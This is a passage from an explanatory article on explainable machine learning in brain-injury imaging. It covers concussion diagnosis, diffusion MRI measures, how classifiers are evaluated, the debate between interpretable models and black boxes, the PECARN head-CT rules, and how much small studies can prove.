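# Explainable machine learning in brain-injury imaging, for clinicians and athletes

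## Brain injuries, brain scans and who needs reasons

Explainable machine learning aims to let people understand and check a computer model's predictions. In brain-injury imaging, models use a CT or MRI scan to estimate whether a brain is injured, how badly, or how recovery will go. Many return only a number, with no explanation of how the scan led to it. Hospitals already use commercial models every day to flag bleeding on head CT, but models that look for concussion in athletes' scans are still research tools.

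Suppose a university footballer has had headaches since a collision two days ago. A routine MRI scan is normal. As a volunteer in a research study, the footballer also has a more detailed scan, and a model rates brain injury as likely. The footballer and the team doctor both ask why. The doctor's examination was inconclusive, and the doctor has to decide whether the footballer can train next week.

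*Clinical utility of diffusion tensor imaging in sport-related concussion* (Patil, Kata and colleagues, 2025) describes a real model close to this one. Ly and colleagues built it in 2022 from cognitive tests and detailed MRI of 29 concussed university athletes and 48 controls. Its overall accuracy was 74%, and it detected 64% of the concussions. Asking athletes about their symptoms was still more accurate. So a doctor needs to know both the reasons behind such a prediction and how far to trust it, which depends on what a concussion is and what a scan can detect.

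### Diagnosing concussion and more severe injury

A traumatic brain injury is damage or disturbance to the brain from an outside force, and concussion is the mild form. The usual definition in sport comes from an expert panel that met in Amsterdam in 2022. *Consensus statement on concussion in sport* (Patricios, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) describes an injury in which a blow to the head, neck or body transmits force to the brain and sets off chemical and metabolic changes. Symptoms can start at once or build over minutes or hours, and they commonly clear within days. CT and standard MRI show no abnormality. The definition received 78.6% of the panel's vote, just short of the 80% required for consensus. The statement includes a dissenting opinion that concussion symptoms are non-specific, and that a definition based only on symptoms would greatly increase false-positive diagnoses.

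The Amsterdam definition has no diagnostic criteria. Charney, Glajchen and colleagues (2026) found in *The second decade of DTI in TBI part 1* that the main clinical guidelines have largely converged on a working definition: an impact to the head that causes neurological symptoms, with loss of consciousness of no more than 30 minutes, memory loss of no more than 24 hours, and/or a score of 13 to 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale. The scale adds points for eye opening, speech and movement, and runs from 3 (no response) to 15 (fully responsive). A score of 9 to 12 counts as moderate injury and 3 to 8 as severe.

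At a match, a player who loses consciousness, has a seizure, staggers or seems confused should come off at once. A clinician then works through the Sport Concussion Assessment Tool 6 (SCAT6), which combines symptom ratings with tests of memory, concentration and balance. Patricios and colleagues allow at least 10 to 15 minutes for a proper screen. The tool works best in the first 72 hours after injury, and clinicians use an office version after that. For football, the *Football-Specific On-Pitch Concussion Assessment Protocol* (2026) adds a standard check during play, though its diagnostic accuracy still needs evaluation.

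All of this depends on what the athlete reports. Healthy people commonly have the same symptoms, as do people with migraine, neck injuries or anxiety. In *Safeguarding Athletes Against Head Injuries Through Advances in Technology*, Tjønndal and Røsten (2022) write that players and coaches may also avoid reporting a head injury before an important competition, because a diagnosis brings a compulsory lay-off in many sports. In *Three Decades of AI in Sports-Related Concussion Research*, Ellethy, Kamalpour and colleagues (2026) describe concussion as one of the least objectively diagnosed injuries in competitive sport. They also found that research has focused more on severe injury. Across 1,950 publications, terms specific to sports concussion appeared 4.4 times less often than clinical terms for severe injury.

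More severe injury is easier to recognise. Emergency doctors score the patient on the Glasgow Coma Scale, check whether the pupils react to light, and order a CT scan. But the labels "mild", "moderate" and "severe" reduce very different injuries to one number. An international group has proposed replacing them with a four-part description called CBI-M, which covers clinical examination, blood biomarkers, imaging, and modifiers such as age and earlier injuries. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2025) reported that trauma centres were phasing it in on a trial basis. In *The CBI-M framework for characterization of traumatic brain injury*, Pisică, Mikolić and colleagues (2026) have since carried out a first large test, using data from 7,061 patients in Europe, Israel and the United States. They want further validation before hospitals adopt it widely.

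### What each scan measures

Computed tomography (CT) uses X-rays from many angles to build a map of tissue density, on which fresh blood and broken bone stand out. In *Neuroimaging Characterization of Acute Traumatic Brain Injury with Focus on Frontline Clinicians*, Mac Donald, Yuh and colleagues (2025) explain that CT is the first scan used almost everywhere because it takes under 15 seconds, covers the skull, face and neck in one session, and has no absolute contraindication. But CT misses a lot. In the two patient groups that Pisică and colleagues analysed, 37% and 51% of patients had no abnormality on CT, although doctors had seen a reason to scan all of them.

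Structural magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnet and radio waves to picture soft tissue. It is better than CT at finding small bruises, tiny bleeds and some damage to nerve fibres. According to Mac Donald and colleagues, certain MRI sequences find lesions in 25 to 30% of patients whose CT scan looked normal. But MRI is slower and less widely available than CT, and staff must first check each patient for metal implants and other hazards. Most practice guidelines either don't cover its routine use in acute injury or describe the evidence for it as insufficient. Radiologists can also misjudge what caused a visible lesion. Mac Donald and colleagues cite a post-mortem study of lesions that radiologists would usually have read as torn nerve fibres. In 37% of these lesions, the tissue contained small bleeds but no confirmed fibre damage.

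Diffusion MRI, the detailed scan in the footballer's case, measures how water moves through tissue. The brain's white matter consists of long nerve fibres (axons) in fatty sheaths, and water moves more easily along them than across. For each small cube of the image, or voxel, the software estimates three diffusion rates at right angles, λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃. Their average is the mean diffusivity (MD). How unequal they are gives the fractional anisotropy (FA), which runs from 0 (the same in all directions) to 1 (movement along a single line):

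FA = √( 3/2 × [(λ₁ − MD)² + (λ₂ − MD)² + (λ₃ − MD)²] / [λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃²] )

A healthy bundle of nerve fibres might have diffusion rates of 1.7, 0.3 and 0.3, in thousandths of a square millimetre per second. Its mean diffusivity (MD) would be 0.77 and its fractional anisotropy (FA) 0.80. If damage to the sheaths around the fibres lets more water leak sideways and raises the two smaller rates to 0.5, MD rises to 0.90 and FA falls to 0.65. Researchers usually look for this pattern after an injury.

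In concussed athletes, the pattern is unreliable in the first two to three weeks after injury, when a team doctor would want it. Patil and colleagues reviewed 26 studies, most of them small and 14 with only male participants, and found that the measures went up in some studies and down in others during those weeks. Lancaster and colleagues found lower MD in 26 football players a day after concussion, but Wu and colleagues found higher MD in 82 college athletes after one to two days. Swelling may explain part of this, because it can squeeze the space around the axons and raise FA before any later loss of fibres lowers it. Patil and colleagues judge the findings beyond one month to be consistent, with lower FA or higher MD. This slightly overstates the consistency, because their table includes a study that found higher FA in ice hockey players scanned about three months after injury on average.

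Charney and colleagues reviewed 325 studies of mild brain injury from any cause. Of the 148 that found a significant difference in fractional anisotropy (FA), 109 found it lower in injured people, 30 found it higher, and nine found both, depending on the brain region or the time. Among comparable studies of moderate and severe injury, 98.7% found it lower. The link between FA and post-concussive symptoms is also weak, since nine of the 15 studies that looked for one found none.

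Even a reliable difference between groups may be of little use for assessing one person. Patil and colleagues cite a study of professional boxers that measured FA at the rear of the corpus callosum, the large bridge of fibres between the two halves of the brain. FA averaged 0.84 in the boxers and 0.87 in controls. Within each group, the standard deviation was 0.04, more than the gap between the averages. If both groups follow a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the averages would misclassify about 35% of people. Injuries also occur in different places in different people, so an average over many patients can miss damage that only one of them has. Fewer than 10% of the studies in Charney and colleagues' review analysed people one at a time.

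Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow nerve cell activity, while a person rests or does a task. The few studies of concussed athletes are small, and activity is higher than normal in some studies and lower in others.

Patricios and colleagues conclude that advanced imaging is valuable for research but not yet suited to routine use. They add that physiological changes seem to outlast symptoms and signs, and that nobody knows whether those changes are harmful, adaptive or benign. A model built on such scans could therefore detect a real difference in the footballer's brain without the team doctor knowing what to do about it.

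### How researchers train and test a classifier

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, here injured and uninjured. Researchers label each scan with the person's known status. During training, the software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The researchers then test the model on people whose scans were not used in training. Without that step, a model that had only memorised its training cases, a fault called overfitting, would look excellent. Testing on held-back people from the same hospital or team is called internal validation. External validation, a harder test, uses people from somewhere else, with different scanners and diagnostic practices.

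In concussion research, the label on each training scan is a doctor's diagnosis, with all the weaknesses described above. A model trained on these labels learns to reproduce doctors' judgements, including some of the wrong ones. When the model and the team doctor disagree about the footballer, there is no third test to show which is right.

Most classifiers output a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which the score counts as positive. Sensitivity is the share of injured people whom the model marks as positive, and specificity is the share of uninjured people whom it marks as negative. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in sports medicine* (Lindskog, Heder Ternell and colleagues, 2026) lists a concussion classifier that combines electrical recordings from the scalp (EEG) with cognitive tests and symptom lists. Tested on 580 athletes, it had a sensitivity of 86.0%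 and a specificity of 70.8%. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 athletes were concussed, the classifier would detect 86 of them and miss 14, and it would wrongly mark about 263 of the other 900 as positive.

| | Model positive | Model negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concussed | 86 | 14 | 100 |
| Not concussed | 263 | 637 | 900 |

Only 86 of the 349 athletes with a positive result are concussed, about one in four. In the original study, 62% of those with a positive result were concussed, because a much larger share of its athletes (about 36%, working back from the published rates) had a concussion. The same model with the same threshold can therefore give a positive result that is probably right in a clinic for suspected concussions but probably wrong in a screening of the whole squad.

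The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes a classifier's performance across all thresholds. Researchers vary the threshold across its full range, plot sensitivity against the share of uninjured people wrongly flagged, and measure the area beneath the line. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen injured person scores higher than a randomly chosen uninjured one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1.0 is perfect. The EEG classifier reached 0.89. Pisică and colleagues' full CBI-M models reached 0.89 in the European data and 0.91 in the American data for predicting death within six months, but their performance for survivors' quality of life was modest.

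A model's score can be trusted as a probability only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of athletes given a score of 70% turn out to be injured. A high AUC does not guarantee this. Lindskog and colleagues found that few of the 97 sports-medicine studies they reviewed reported calibration. Most of the studies relied on existing records and internal validation, and only one tried to use a model to prevent injuries. If the footballer is told that an injury is "likely", he or she can fairly ask whether anyone has checked the model's calibration.

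### Kinds of explanation

*Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) surveys about 409 brain-imaging studies that used explanation methods, and notes that the field still has no formal definition of "explainability" or "interpretability". Informally, an interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. A decision tree with a handful of branches qualifies, because a person can start with the symptom score, go left or right, look at the days since injury, and read off the answer. A large tree may not, since nobody could trace it in a reasonable time.

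A deep neural network is a black box because it passes the scan through many layers of arithmetic, with too many adjustable numbers for anyone to follow. Engineers understand how it learns in general, but they cannot read off which associations it has learned, and some of those may be artefacts. If most of the concussed athletes in the training data were scanned on one machine and most of the controls on another, the network may have learned to recognise the scanner. A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's prediction that a separate method produces afterwards. It may be a set of attributions, which are numbers for how much each input contributed, or a heat map that shows those numbers in colour over the scan. Because the explanation comes from outside the model, it can be wrong about how the model reached its prediction. A small decision tree avoids this problem because people can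 read the model's own steps directly.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as how much high diffusivity in the corpus callosum contributed to a particular footballer's score. A global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour, for example that it relies mainly on five white-matter regions and hardly at all on age. The two can differ because an input that seldom matters may decide a particular case. Global explanations are very hard to obtain for deep networks, and Rahman and colleagues report that medical imaging mostly uses local, post hoc ones.

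Disclosure means reporting how the model was made and tested, including who was in the training data, which scanners were used, and how often the model was wrong and for whom. These facts don't explain any single prediction, but they can still be the most useful thing to know. If the footballer is a woman and the training data came only from men, as in 14 of the diffusion studies that Patil and colleagues reviewed, that fact may do more than any heat map to show how seriously to take the score.

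### Who asks, and what they need to know

A radiologist reading a head CT wants to know where the suspected bleed is, and whether it is a bleed or a streak in the image. An outline on the scan, called a localisation overlay, helps with that in seconds, because the radiologist can look at the spot and judge. It doesn't show why the model marked that spot. An emergency doctor has to decide whether to call a neurosurgeon, keep the patient in or send them home. That doctor most urgently needs test results showing how often the tool misses bleeding in patients like this one.

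The team doctor has no visible lesion to check the score against. The doctor needs to know whether the score adds anything to the SCAT6 and the examination, and whether something other than last week's collision, such as an old concussion or an unfamiliar scanner, could have produced it. A local explanation might help if it is correct.

Athletes want to know whether they are hurt, when they can play and whether the injury will get worse. They can't learn this from a list of brain regions, and careless wording can do harm. Mac Donald and colleagues note that inconsistent terms can make patients' anxiety worse, that specialties define "concussion" differently, and that "mild" is no better. They recommend building a "patient translator" alongside new reporting systems to help patients and families understand imaging findings.

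Developers mostly want global explanations, to find out whether the model has learned something about injury or a shortcut that will fail at another hospital. Researchers may also hope for a new clue to the biology of concussion.

Advocates of explainable models, including Edelstein, Gutterman and colleagues (2024) in *Assessment of Sports Concussion in Female Athletes*, expect them to bring trust, better-informed decisions and fairer care. Testing that claim requires separate evidence that an explanation is easy to understand, that it is faithful (it correctly describes what the model used) and that it improves people's decisions. A coloured patch over the corpus callosum would probably satisfy the footballer whether or not the model relied on that region. A faithful account might list hundreds of small contributions without helping the team doctor understand the prediction. Even with a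 clear and faithful explanation, a doctor can still follow a wrong prediction, perhaps more readily because it came with a reason.

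## Choosing between a simple model and a black box

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation, but many developers choose black boxes because they expect them to be more accurate. Whether they are right depends largely on the input data. The evidence for models that use examination findings and test results is quite different from the evidence for models that use raw scans.

### Rudin's argument and the reply about images

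Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. The claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns a person can understand, such as age or number of times vomited. Rudin argues that when such data is well prepared, neural networks and other complex methods usually do little better than a regression or a short list of rules. In Rudin's example, a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading its models, noticing mistakes in the data and correcting them.

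Rudin also objects to post hoc explanations in principle. If an explanation matched a black box in every case, it could replace the black box. An explanation that is simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model for 90% of patients, it is wrong for the other 10%, and the doctor can't tell which patients those are. This argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the whole model. A narrower statement, such as "this score depended mostly on the corpus callosum", leaves a lot out but can still be true.

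Other arguments concern everyday use. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain an error. In data from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences were about as accurate as COMPAS. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Similarly, a team doctor given an unexplained concussion score can't tell whether it already reflects an old injury, and so doesn't know whether to allow for the injury separately.

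Readable models take more work to build. Rudin describes software that searches for the model with the lowest value of

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

where size might be the number of rules and λ is the price of each one. If λ is 0.01, the software adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best answer can take enormous computing effort, and experts in the field must first decide what would count as readable. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer secret models. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require makers to report how well an interpretable model did on the same task.

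The usual argument for deep networks is that scans are not structured data. A brain MRI can contain millions of voxels, and the brightness of any one means almost nothing by itself. Rahman and colleagues explain that older machine-learning methods need people to choose measurements first, such as the volume of the hippocampus, and do much worse on raw images. Choosing measurements takes expertise and builds in assumptions about where the injury will appear. A deep network can find useful patterns without that step.

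Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in image analysis, but believes developers can build some interpretability into an image model without losing accuracy. Rahman and colleagues are more cautious about such designs. They still consider a network a black box if it produces explanations along with its predictions, and they want researchers to check those explanations like any others.

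### Three tests of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that people use "interpretable" for several different properties, and separates three kinds of transparency.

A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time, which is close to the informal meaning of "interpretable." This depends more on the model's size than its type. Lipton points out that a linear model with a huge number of terms, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a small neural network. A person may also be able to follow a tree for one patient but not as a whole, since a single path might have six questions in a tree with hundreds of branches. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, limits the depth of its decision trees to address this.

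Decomposability means that each input, number and calculation in a model has a plain meaning. The input "lost consciousness for more than five seconds" has one, but an input that blends 200 brain measurements into one number does not, even in a formula with only two terms. The weights in a linear model usually have a plain meaning, but they can mislead because they depend on which other inputs the developers included.

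Algorithmic transparency concerns how a model is trained. Training an ordinary linear or logistic regression provably leads to a single best solution, so two teams with the same data and settings will get the same model. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and two training runs on the same scans can produce different networks. Lipton adds that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. For example, a team doctor can give reasons for a diagnosis, but nobody can trace the calculation in the doctor's brain.

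### A simple model in daily use

Emergency doctors already use a model that easily passes the first two tests. Most children who hit their heads have no serious injury, and a CT scan exposes them to radiation. *When is it safe to forego a CT in kids* (Jones and Patrick, 2010) cites an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 5,000 head CT scans causes a fatal cancer, with the highest risk in the youngest children. *Children With Minor Blunt Head Trauma Presenting to the Emergency Department* (Nigrovic and Kuppermann, 2019) notes that newer scanners can use lower doses.

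The Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN) set out to identify children who could safely go without a scan. Its study, *Identification of children at very low risk of clinically-important brain injuries* (Kuppermann, Holmes and colleagues, 2009), enrolled 42,412 children at 25 North American emergency departments. All had a Glasgow Coma Scale score of 14 or 15 and arrived within 24 hours of injury. An injury counted as clinically important if the child died, needed brain surgery, needed a breathing tube for more than 24 hours or spent at least two nights in hospital. Only 376 children (0.9%) had such an injury, and 60 of them had surgery. Doctors scanned 35% of the children.

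The researchers derived the rules from 33,785 of the children and kept the other 8,627 for testing. They considered only signs on which different examiners tended to agree. Very young children can't describe a headache, so there are two versions, each with six risk factors:

| Under 2 years | 2 years and older |
|---|---|
| Altered mental status | Altered mental status |
| Skull fracture that the doctor can feel | Signs of a fracture at the base of the skull |
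| Loss of consciousness for 5 seconds or more | Any loss of consciousness |
| Severe cause of injury, such as a fall of more than 3 feet | Severe cause of injury, such as a fall of more than 5 feet |
| Scalp swelling anywhere except the forehead | Vomiting |
| Acting abnormally, according to a parent | Severe headache |

A child with either of the first two factors has a risk of just over 4%, and Jones and Patrick say doctors should definitely scan. A child with just one of the other four has a risk below 1%, and the doctor can scan or watch the child for a while. A child with none of the six doesn't need a scan. *PECARN Head Injury Rule* (Chasm, 2013) puts the risk for that group below 0.02% in children under two and below 0.05% in older ones.

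Jones and Patrick describe a boy of 22 months who fell from a chair an hour ago and has an egg-sized lump on his forehead. His mother wants to know whether he needs a scan. The doctor uses the left-hand column. The boy is alert, did not lose consciousness, and has no fracture that the doctor can feel. The seat was about 2 feet high, below the 3-foot limit. The lump doesn't count because it is on the forehead. His mother says he has behaved normally since the fall. With no risk factors, his chance of an important injury is below one in 5,000, no higher than the lowest estimate of the cancer risk from the scan.

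The doctor can also see what would change the answer. If the lump were on the side of the head, the boy would move into the middle group, and watching him for a few hours would be reasonable. The mother can follow this too, without extra software to explain it.

The rules have also performed well in new patients. *PECARN prediction rules for CT imaging of children* (Holmes, Yen and colleagues, 2024) covers 19,999 more children at six US emergency departments. Clinicians recorded the risk factors before anyone saw the CT results.

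| Test | Age | Important injuries caught | Children rated very low risk | Injuries missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Under 2 | 25 of 25 | 1,176 | 0 |
| 2009 | 2 and older | 61 of 63 | 3,800 | 2 |
| 2024 | Under 2 | 42 of 42 | 2,940 | 0 |
| 2024 | 2 and older | 168 of 170 | 6,017 | 2 |

Across both tests, the rules caught 296 of 300 important injuries, and none of the four children they missed needed brain surgery. In the 2009 test, about a fifth of the children doctors scanned were in the very-low-risk group, so following the rules could have spared them the radiation.

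These results come with many false alarms. According to the *Italian guidelines on the assessment and management of pediatric head injury*, only 2.4% of the younger children and 2.2% of the older ones who had a risk factor in the 2009 test turned out to have an important injury. The researchers accepted this because they treated one missed injury as equal to 500 false alarms. Accuracy would have been a poor target, because a model that called every child uninjured would be right 99.1% of the time but miss every child who needed surgery.

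It is also easy to see what a short rule leaves out. Seizures are not on the PECARN list, probably because they were too rare in the study to stand out. Nigrovic and Kuppermann advise doctors to be quick to scan a child who has had one, and a doctor can easily add that to a list of six items. They also report that experienced clinicians at large children's hospitals in Australia and New Zealand caught about as many important injuries as the rules did, with fewer false alarms. Those clinicians probably knew the rules already, and doctors who see fewer injured children may not do as well.

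However, a readable rule isn't necessarily useful. CHALICE, a British rule with 14 factors, was also very sensitive, but applying it to a group of Australian children would have raised the share who had a CT scan from 19% to 46%. Jones and Patrick warn that clinicians can't use the PECARN rules to decide whether a high-school athlete should finish the football season, because the rules were designed only to find dangerous injuries.

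### Machine-learned rules for the same problem

Researchers have used software to look for better rules in PECARN's large public dataset. In *Comparison of Machine Learning Optimal Classification Trees*, Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues (2019) used software that chooses all the branches of a decision tree together. Older programs choose one branch at a time and never revise it, so a poor early choice can make the rest of the tree worse. The newer method can find a better tree, but it can also fit chance patterns in the training data.

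*Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* (2022) describes a method that adds up the results of several small trees. Splitting the children by age leaves fewer of them to learn each rule from, so one version first estimates how closely each child resembles the under-twos or the older group. When building the model for each group, it then gives more weight to the children who resemble that group. Both methods produce a model that a doctor could still read on paper.

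Extra complexity can also reduce accuracy. *Statistical and machine learning approaches to predict the necessity for computed tomography* describes decision trees of different depths trained on another group of children with mild head injuries. Performance on the test data peaked at three levels of questions and then fell, so for these children the deeper trees were harder to read and also predicted less well.

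Black boxes can still help researchers find a simple rule. In *A deep neural network framework to derive interpretable decision rules*, Zou, Mi and colleagues (2023) compared four black boxes on 24 features of head-injured children under two, to find which features mattered and build decision rules from those. Rudin approves of this use because the black box helps researchers explore the data and no doctor has to rely on it.

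In the most detailed recent example, a team of clinicians and data scientists worked with a language model. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, gave an AI agent the emergency department notes of 800 children, half of whom had a brain injury, from two campuses of a California hospital. The agent proposed yes-or-no questions, answered them from the notes and chose the five that best predicted injury in a linear model. The team reviewed the result, changed the instructions and ran the process again, for four rounds in all.

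The team rejected the first model even though its AUC of 0.92 was the highest of the four. One of its five questions was whether the child had a brain bleed, but doctors normally learn that from a CT scan, and the model is meant to help them decide whether to order one. Many of the children had arrived from another hospital with a diagnosis already in their notes. Another question was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, which depends on the doctor's writing habits as well as the child's condition. The team removed the children who already had scan results, which left 304 with an injury, and the AUC fell to 0.90. If the model had been a black box, the team might have missed the problem and kept the higher-scoring model.

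In a later check, the AUC was 0.93 at one campus but only 0.71 at the second, which had supplied about a quarter of the data. After the team gave the two campuses equal weight, the AUC at the second campus rose to 0.80 and the overall AUC to 0.91. The final questions covered loss of consciousness, altered mental status, headache, head trauma and normal walking.

The PECARN factors, extracted from the same notes, reached an AUC of only 0.75. The new model also had fewer false alarms when both were set to catch the same share of injuries. These results are weak evidence for replacing PECARN. The researchers had refined their model repeatedly at these two campuses, and it predicted any diagnosed brain injury, including ones PECARN was designed to exclude. PECARN factors may also be missing from a note even when the doctor checked them. The new model would need a test like PECARN's, with doctors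 recording the answers at the bedside before any scan.

### Predicting recovery after severe injury

For adults with more severe injuries, models are usually used to predict who will survive and how well they will recover. Gravesteijn and colleagues compared regression with several machine-learning methods, including random forests and neural networks, in more than 12,000 patients. As the title of their 2020 paper states, the algorithms "performed no better than regression models". Performance varied more between patient groups than between methods, so a developer would probably gain more from varied data than from a more complex model.

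Farzaneh, Williamson and colleagues (2021), in *A hierarchical expert-guided machine learning framework for clinical decision support systems*, tried a compromise between a simple model and a black box. They trained a model made of many small decision trees on 831 patients with moderate or severe brain injury, to predict death or severe disability six months later. They started with 62 inputs and used Shapley values, a kind of attribution, to select the 21 whose effects stayed consistent when they retrained the model on different samples. A neurologist then removed three of these because their effects contradicted medical knowledge. For instance, the model treated current alcohol or drug abuse as a sign of a better recovery.

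Removing 44 of the 62 inputs barely changed the model's performance. In the test group, the AUC stayed at 0.809 and accuracy fell from 75.4% to 74.9%. Based on the published rates, that drop in accuracy amounts to one patient in about 207.

The drug and alcohol input shows why the removal was worthwhile. It raised a patient's predicted chance of a good recovery by 1.4 percentage points on average, and by up to 4.2. Patients who abused substances were younger on average, and they may have received more intensive treatment. Relying on the original model could have led doctors to treat such patients less intensively. The final model is still a black box, because nobody could work through all its trees by hand, but a doctor can understand each of its 18 inputs.

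Doctors may not use a model even when it is good and simple. Hu, van Hoorn and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitators and Barriers of the Use of Prognostic Models*, note that well-validated models exist for predicting recovery in acute neurology but that doctors routinely use only a few. The reasons reported in the 15 studies they reviewed include distrust of the data and worry about losing autonomy, and a readable formula doesn't remove either concern.

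### Linear and deep models on brain MRI

Comparisons of simple and black-box models on brain MRI have given conflicting results. In 2020, Schulz and colleagues predicted people's age and sex from scans in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Deep networks clearly beat linear models on standard collections of everyday images, but the two did equally well on the brain scans. The linear models were still improving as the number of people approached 10,000.

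Abrol and colleagues disputed this kind of result in 2021. They argued that many comparisons had given deep networks measurements prepared in advance, which takes away the networks' main advantage. When they trained networks on whole structural MRI images, the networks did substantially better than standard methods.

The two results are easier to reconcile if a deep network's advantage depends on its input. In a list of measurements from a scan, it may find little that a linear model would miss, but the full image gives it more to find. Both teams, however, could train on thousands of people, and their label was age, which is not in dispute. Concussion researchers usually have fewer than 100 athletes, and their label is a doctor's judgement.

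### What the concussion classifiers achieved

The closest match to the footballer's case is still the model of university athletes, which Ly, Scarneo-Miller and colleagues (2022) describe in *Combining MRI and cognitive evaluation to classify concussion in university athletes*. They tested and scanned 29 concussed athletes and 48 controls from several sites within 72 hours of injury. They built the model using logistic regression and support vector machines, which find the boundary that best separates two groups.

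A delayed memory test alone was 71% accurate and detected 46% of the concussions. Adding mean diffusivity from the MRI raised these figures to 74% and 64%. Calling every athlete uninjured would have been right for 62% of them. The three-point gain in accuracy amounts to about two more athletes classified correctly, and asking about symptoms still worked at least as well. Mean diffusivity did not differ significantly between concussed and uninjured athletes, which makes it hard to say what the classifier learned from it.

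Anderson, Talukdar and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing blood oxygen level-dependent signal variability as a biomarker of brain injury*, studied 50 male rugby players: 29 with one concussion, six with two within 21 days, and 15 with none in the previous three months. The injured players had a functional MRI scan two to five days after injury. The researchers measured how much the signal varied from moment to moment in 200 brain regions and combined this with scores from ImPACT, a computerised cognitive test. Their model was a random forest of 5,000 decision trees, too many for a person to read, although any single tree is readable.

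The forest sorted the players into the three groups with 54% accuracy using ImPACT alone, 58% using the scan alone and 62% using both. Guessing "one concussion" every time would also score 58%, since 29 of the 50 players had a single concussion. The best model therefore classified only two more players correctly than a constant guess would. It labelled 11 of the 15 healthy players as concussed, so a team doctor who relied on it would keep most healthy players off the field. The authors call the signal a promising marker, which their group averages support to some extent but the classifier's results support very little.

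According to Applied Radiology's *AI Processing Tool for MRI Shows Changes in Brain Structure From Concussions* (2023), New York University researchers compared 36 male college athletes in contact sports with 45 in non-contact sports. None had a known concussion during the study period, so the model learned to separate footballers from runners and baseball players rather than to detect concussion, as the publicity suggests. Repeated blows to the head may explain the difference between their brains, but body size, training or anything else that differs between the sports could also contribute. The lead author suggests that the method may help to diagnose concussion, but a study without concussed athletes can't test that.

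HospiMedica's *AI Model Diagnoses Traumatic Brain Injury from MRI Scans With 99% Accuracy* (2024) describes a University of Southern California classifier that uses diffusion MRI to map the connections between brain regions. It reportedly reached 99% accuracy in both training and testing. The article does not give the sample size or explain where the healthy comparison group came from. Both matter, because a classifier that had only learned to recognise the scanner could also score 99%. The figure is also far above the 62% and 74% in the two athlete studies, which is a reason to wait for a test at another hospital before relying on it.

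A team doctor treating a footballer with headaches wants to know whether the cause is a concussion, a migraine or a neck injury. Even a perfect score at separating concussed athletes from healthy people would not show that a model can distinguish these causes. A useful test would compare concussed athletes with others who have the same symptoms for another reason.

### How much a small study can prove

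Suppose a classifier is right for 80% of 77 athletes, the number in Ly and colleagues' study. If the researchers repeated the test with 77 different athletes, they would get a somewhat different figure. The usual formula for this uncertainty is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n is the number of people tested. With p = 0.8 and n = 77, the margin is about 9 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 71% to 89%.

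Suppose a black box correctly classifies three more athletes than a simple model, a lead of 3.9 percentage points. If each model were tested on a separate group of 77 athletes, the margin of error on that lead would be nearly 13 percentage points, so the simple model could easily be the better one.

Testing both models on the same athletes gives a more precise comparison, because only the athletes on whom the models disagree affect the result. Suppose the models disagree about nine athletes, and the black box is right about six of them. The margin of error on its lead shrinks to about 7.6 points, but the interval, from −3.7 to 11.5, still includes zero. Nine tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as six to three about half the time. If these proportions held in a larger group, the researchers would need about 290 athletes for the interval to exclude zero.

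Sensitivity is less certain still, because it is calculated only from the injured people in a study. Ly and colleagues' 64% comes from 29 concussed athletes, so its confidence interval runs from about 47% to 81%. Large studies have the same problem when injuries are rare. PECARN's 2009 test included 2,216 children under two, but only 25 had an important injury. The rule identified all 25, but its true sensitivity could still have been as low as 86%. In the later study it identified 42 out of 42, which raised that lower limit to 93%.

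The formula also assumes that the model was fixed before the test. Small studies often train and test on the same people in turn, and researchers may try several models and report the best. Both practices make the true uncertainty larger than the formula's estimate.

### A rule for choosing

Developers should start with a regression or a short decision tree when a person can name and understand the inputs, such as symptoms, examination findings and test scores. They should switch to a black box only after it has performed better than the simple model on the same new patients, preferably at another hospital, by a margin that is clearly above zero and large enough to change what doctors do. The same applies to brain measurements taken from a scan, especially when the study has only a few dozen injured people.

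For raw scans, a deep network is a reasonable choice if the developers have thousands of scans with reliable labels. They should still report how well a simple model does with measurements from the same scans, as Rudin's weaker proposal would require. No study has established exactly how many scans a deep network needs to be worthwhile for brain injury.

A model needs stronger evidence behind it when its mistakes could do more harm, which depends partly on whether anyone can catch them. If a neural network marks a bleed, a radiologist can check it against the scan, so it matters less that the network is a black box. A team doctor can't check a concussion score that way, and a wrong score could send a concussed footballer back to training. With data from only 77 athletes, a logistic regression with a few inputs that the doctor can understand is the better choice, used alongside the footballer's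 own account of the symptoms.

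## Explaining a prediction made from brain measurements

A logistic regression with a few inputs needs little extra explanation. Each input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average. If a symptom score has a weight of 0.05 and a footballer scores 20 points above average, the score adds 1.0 to the model's total.

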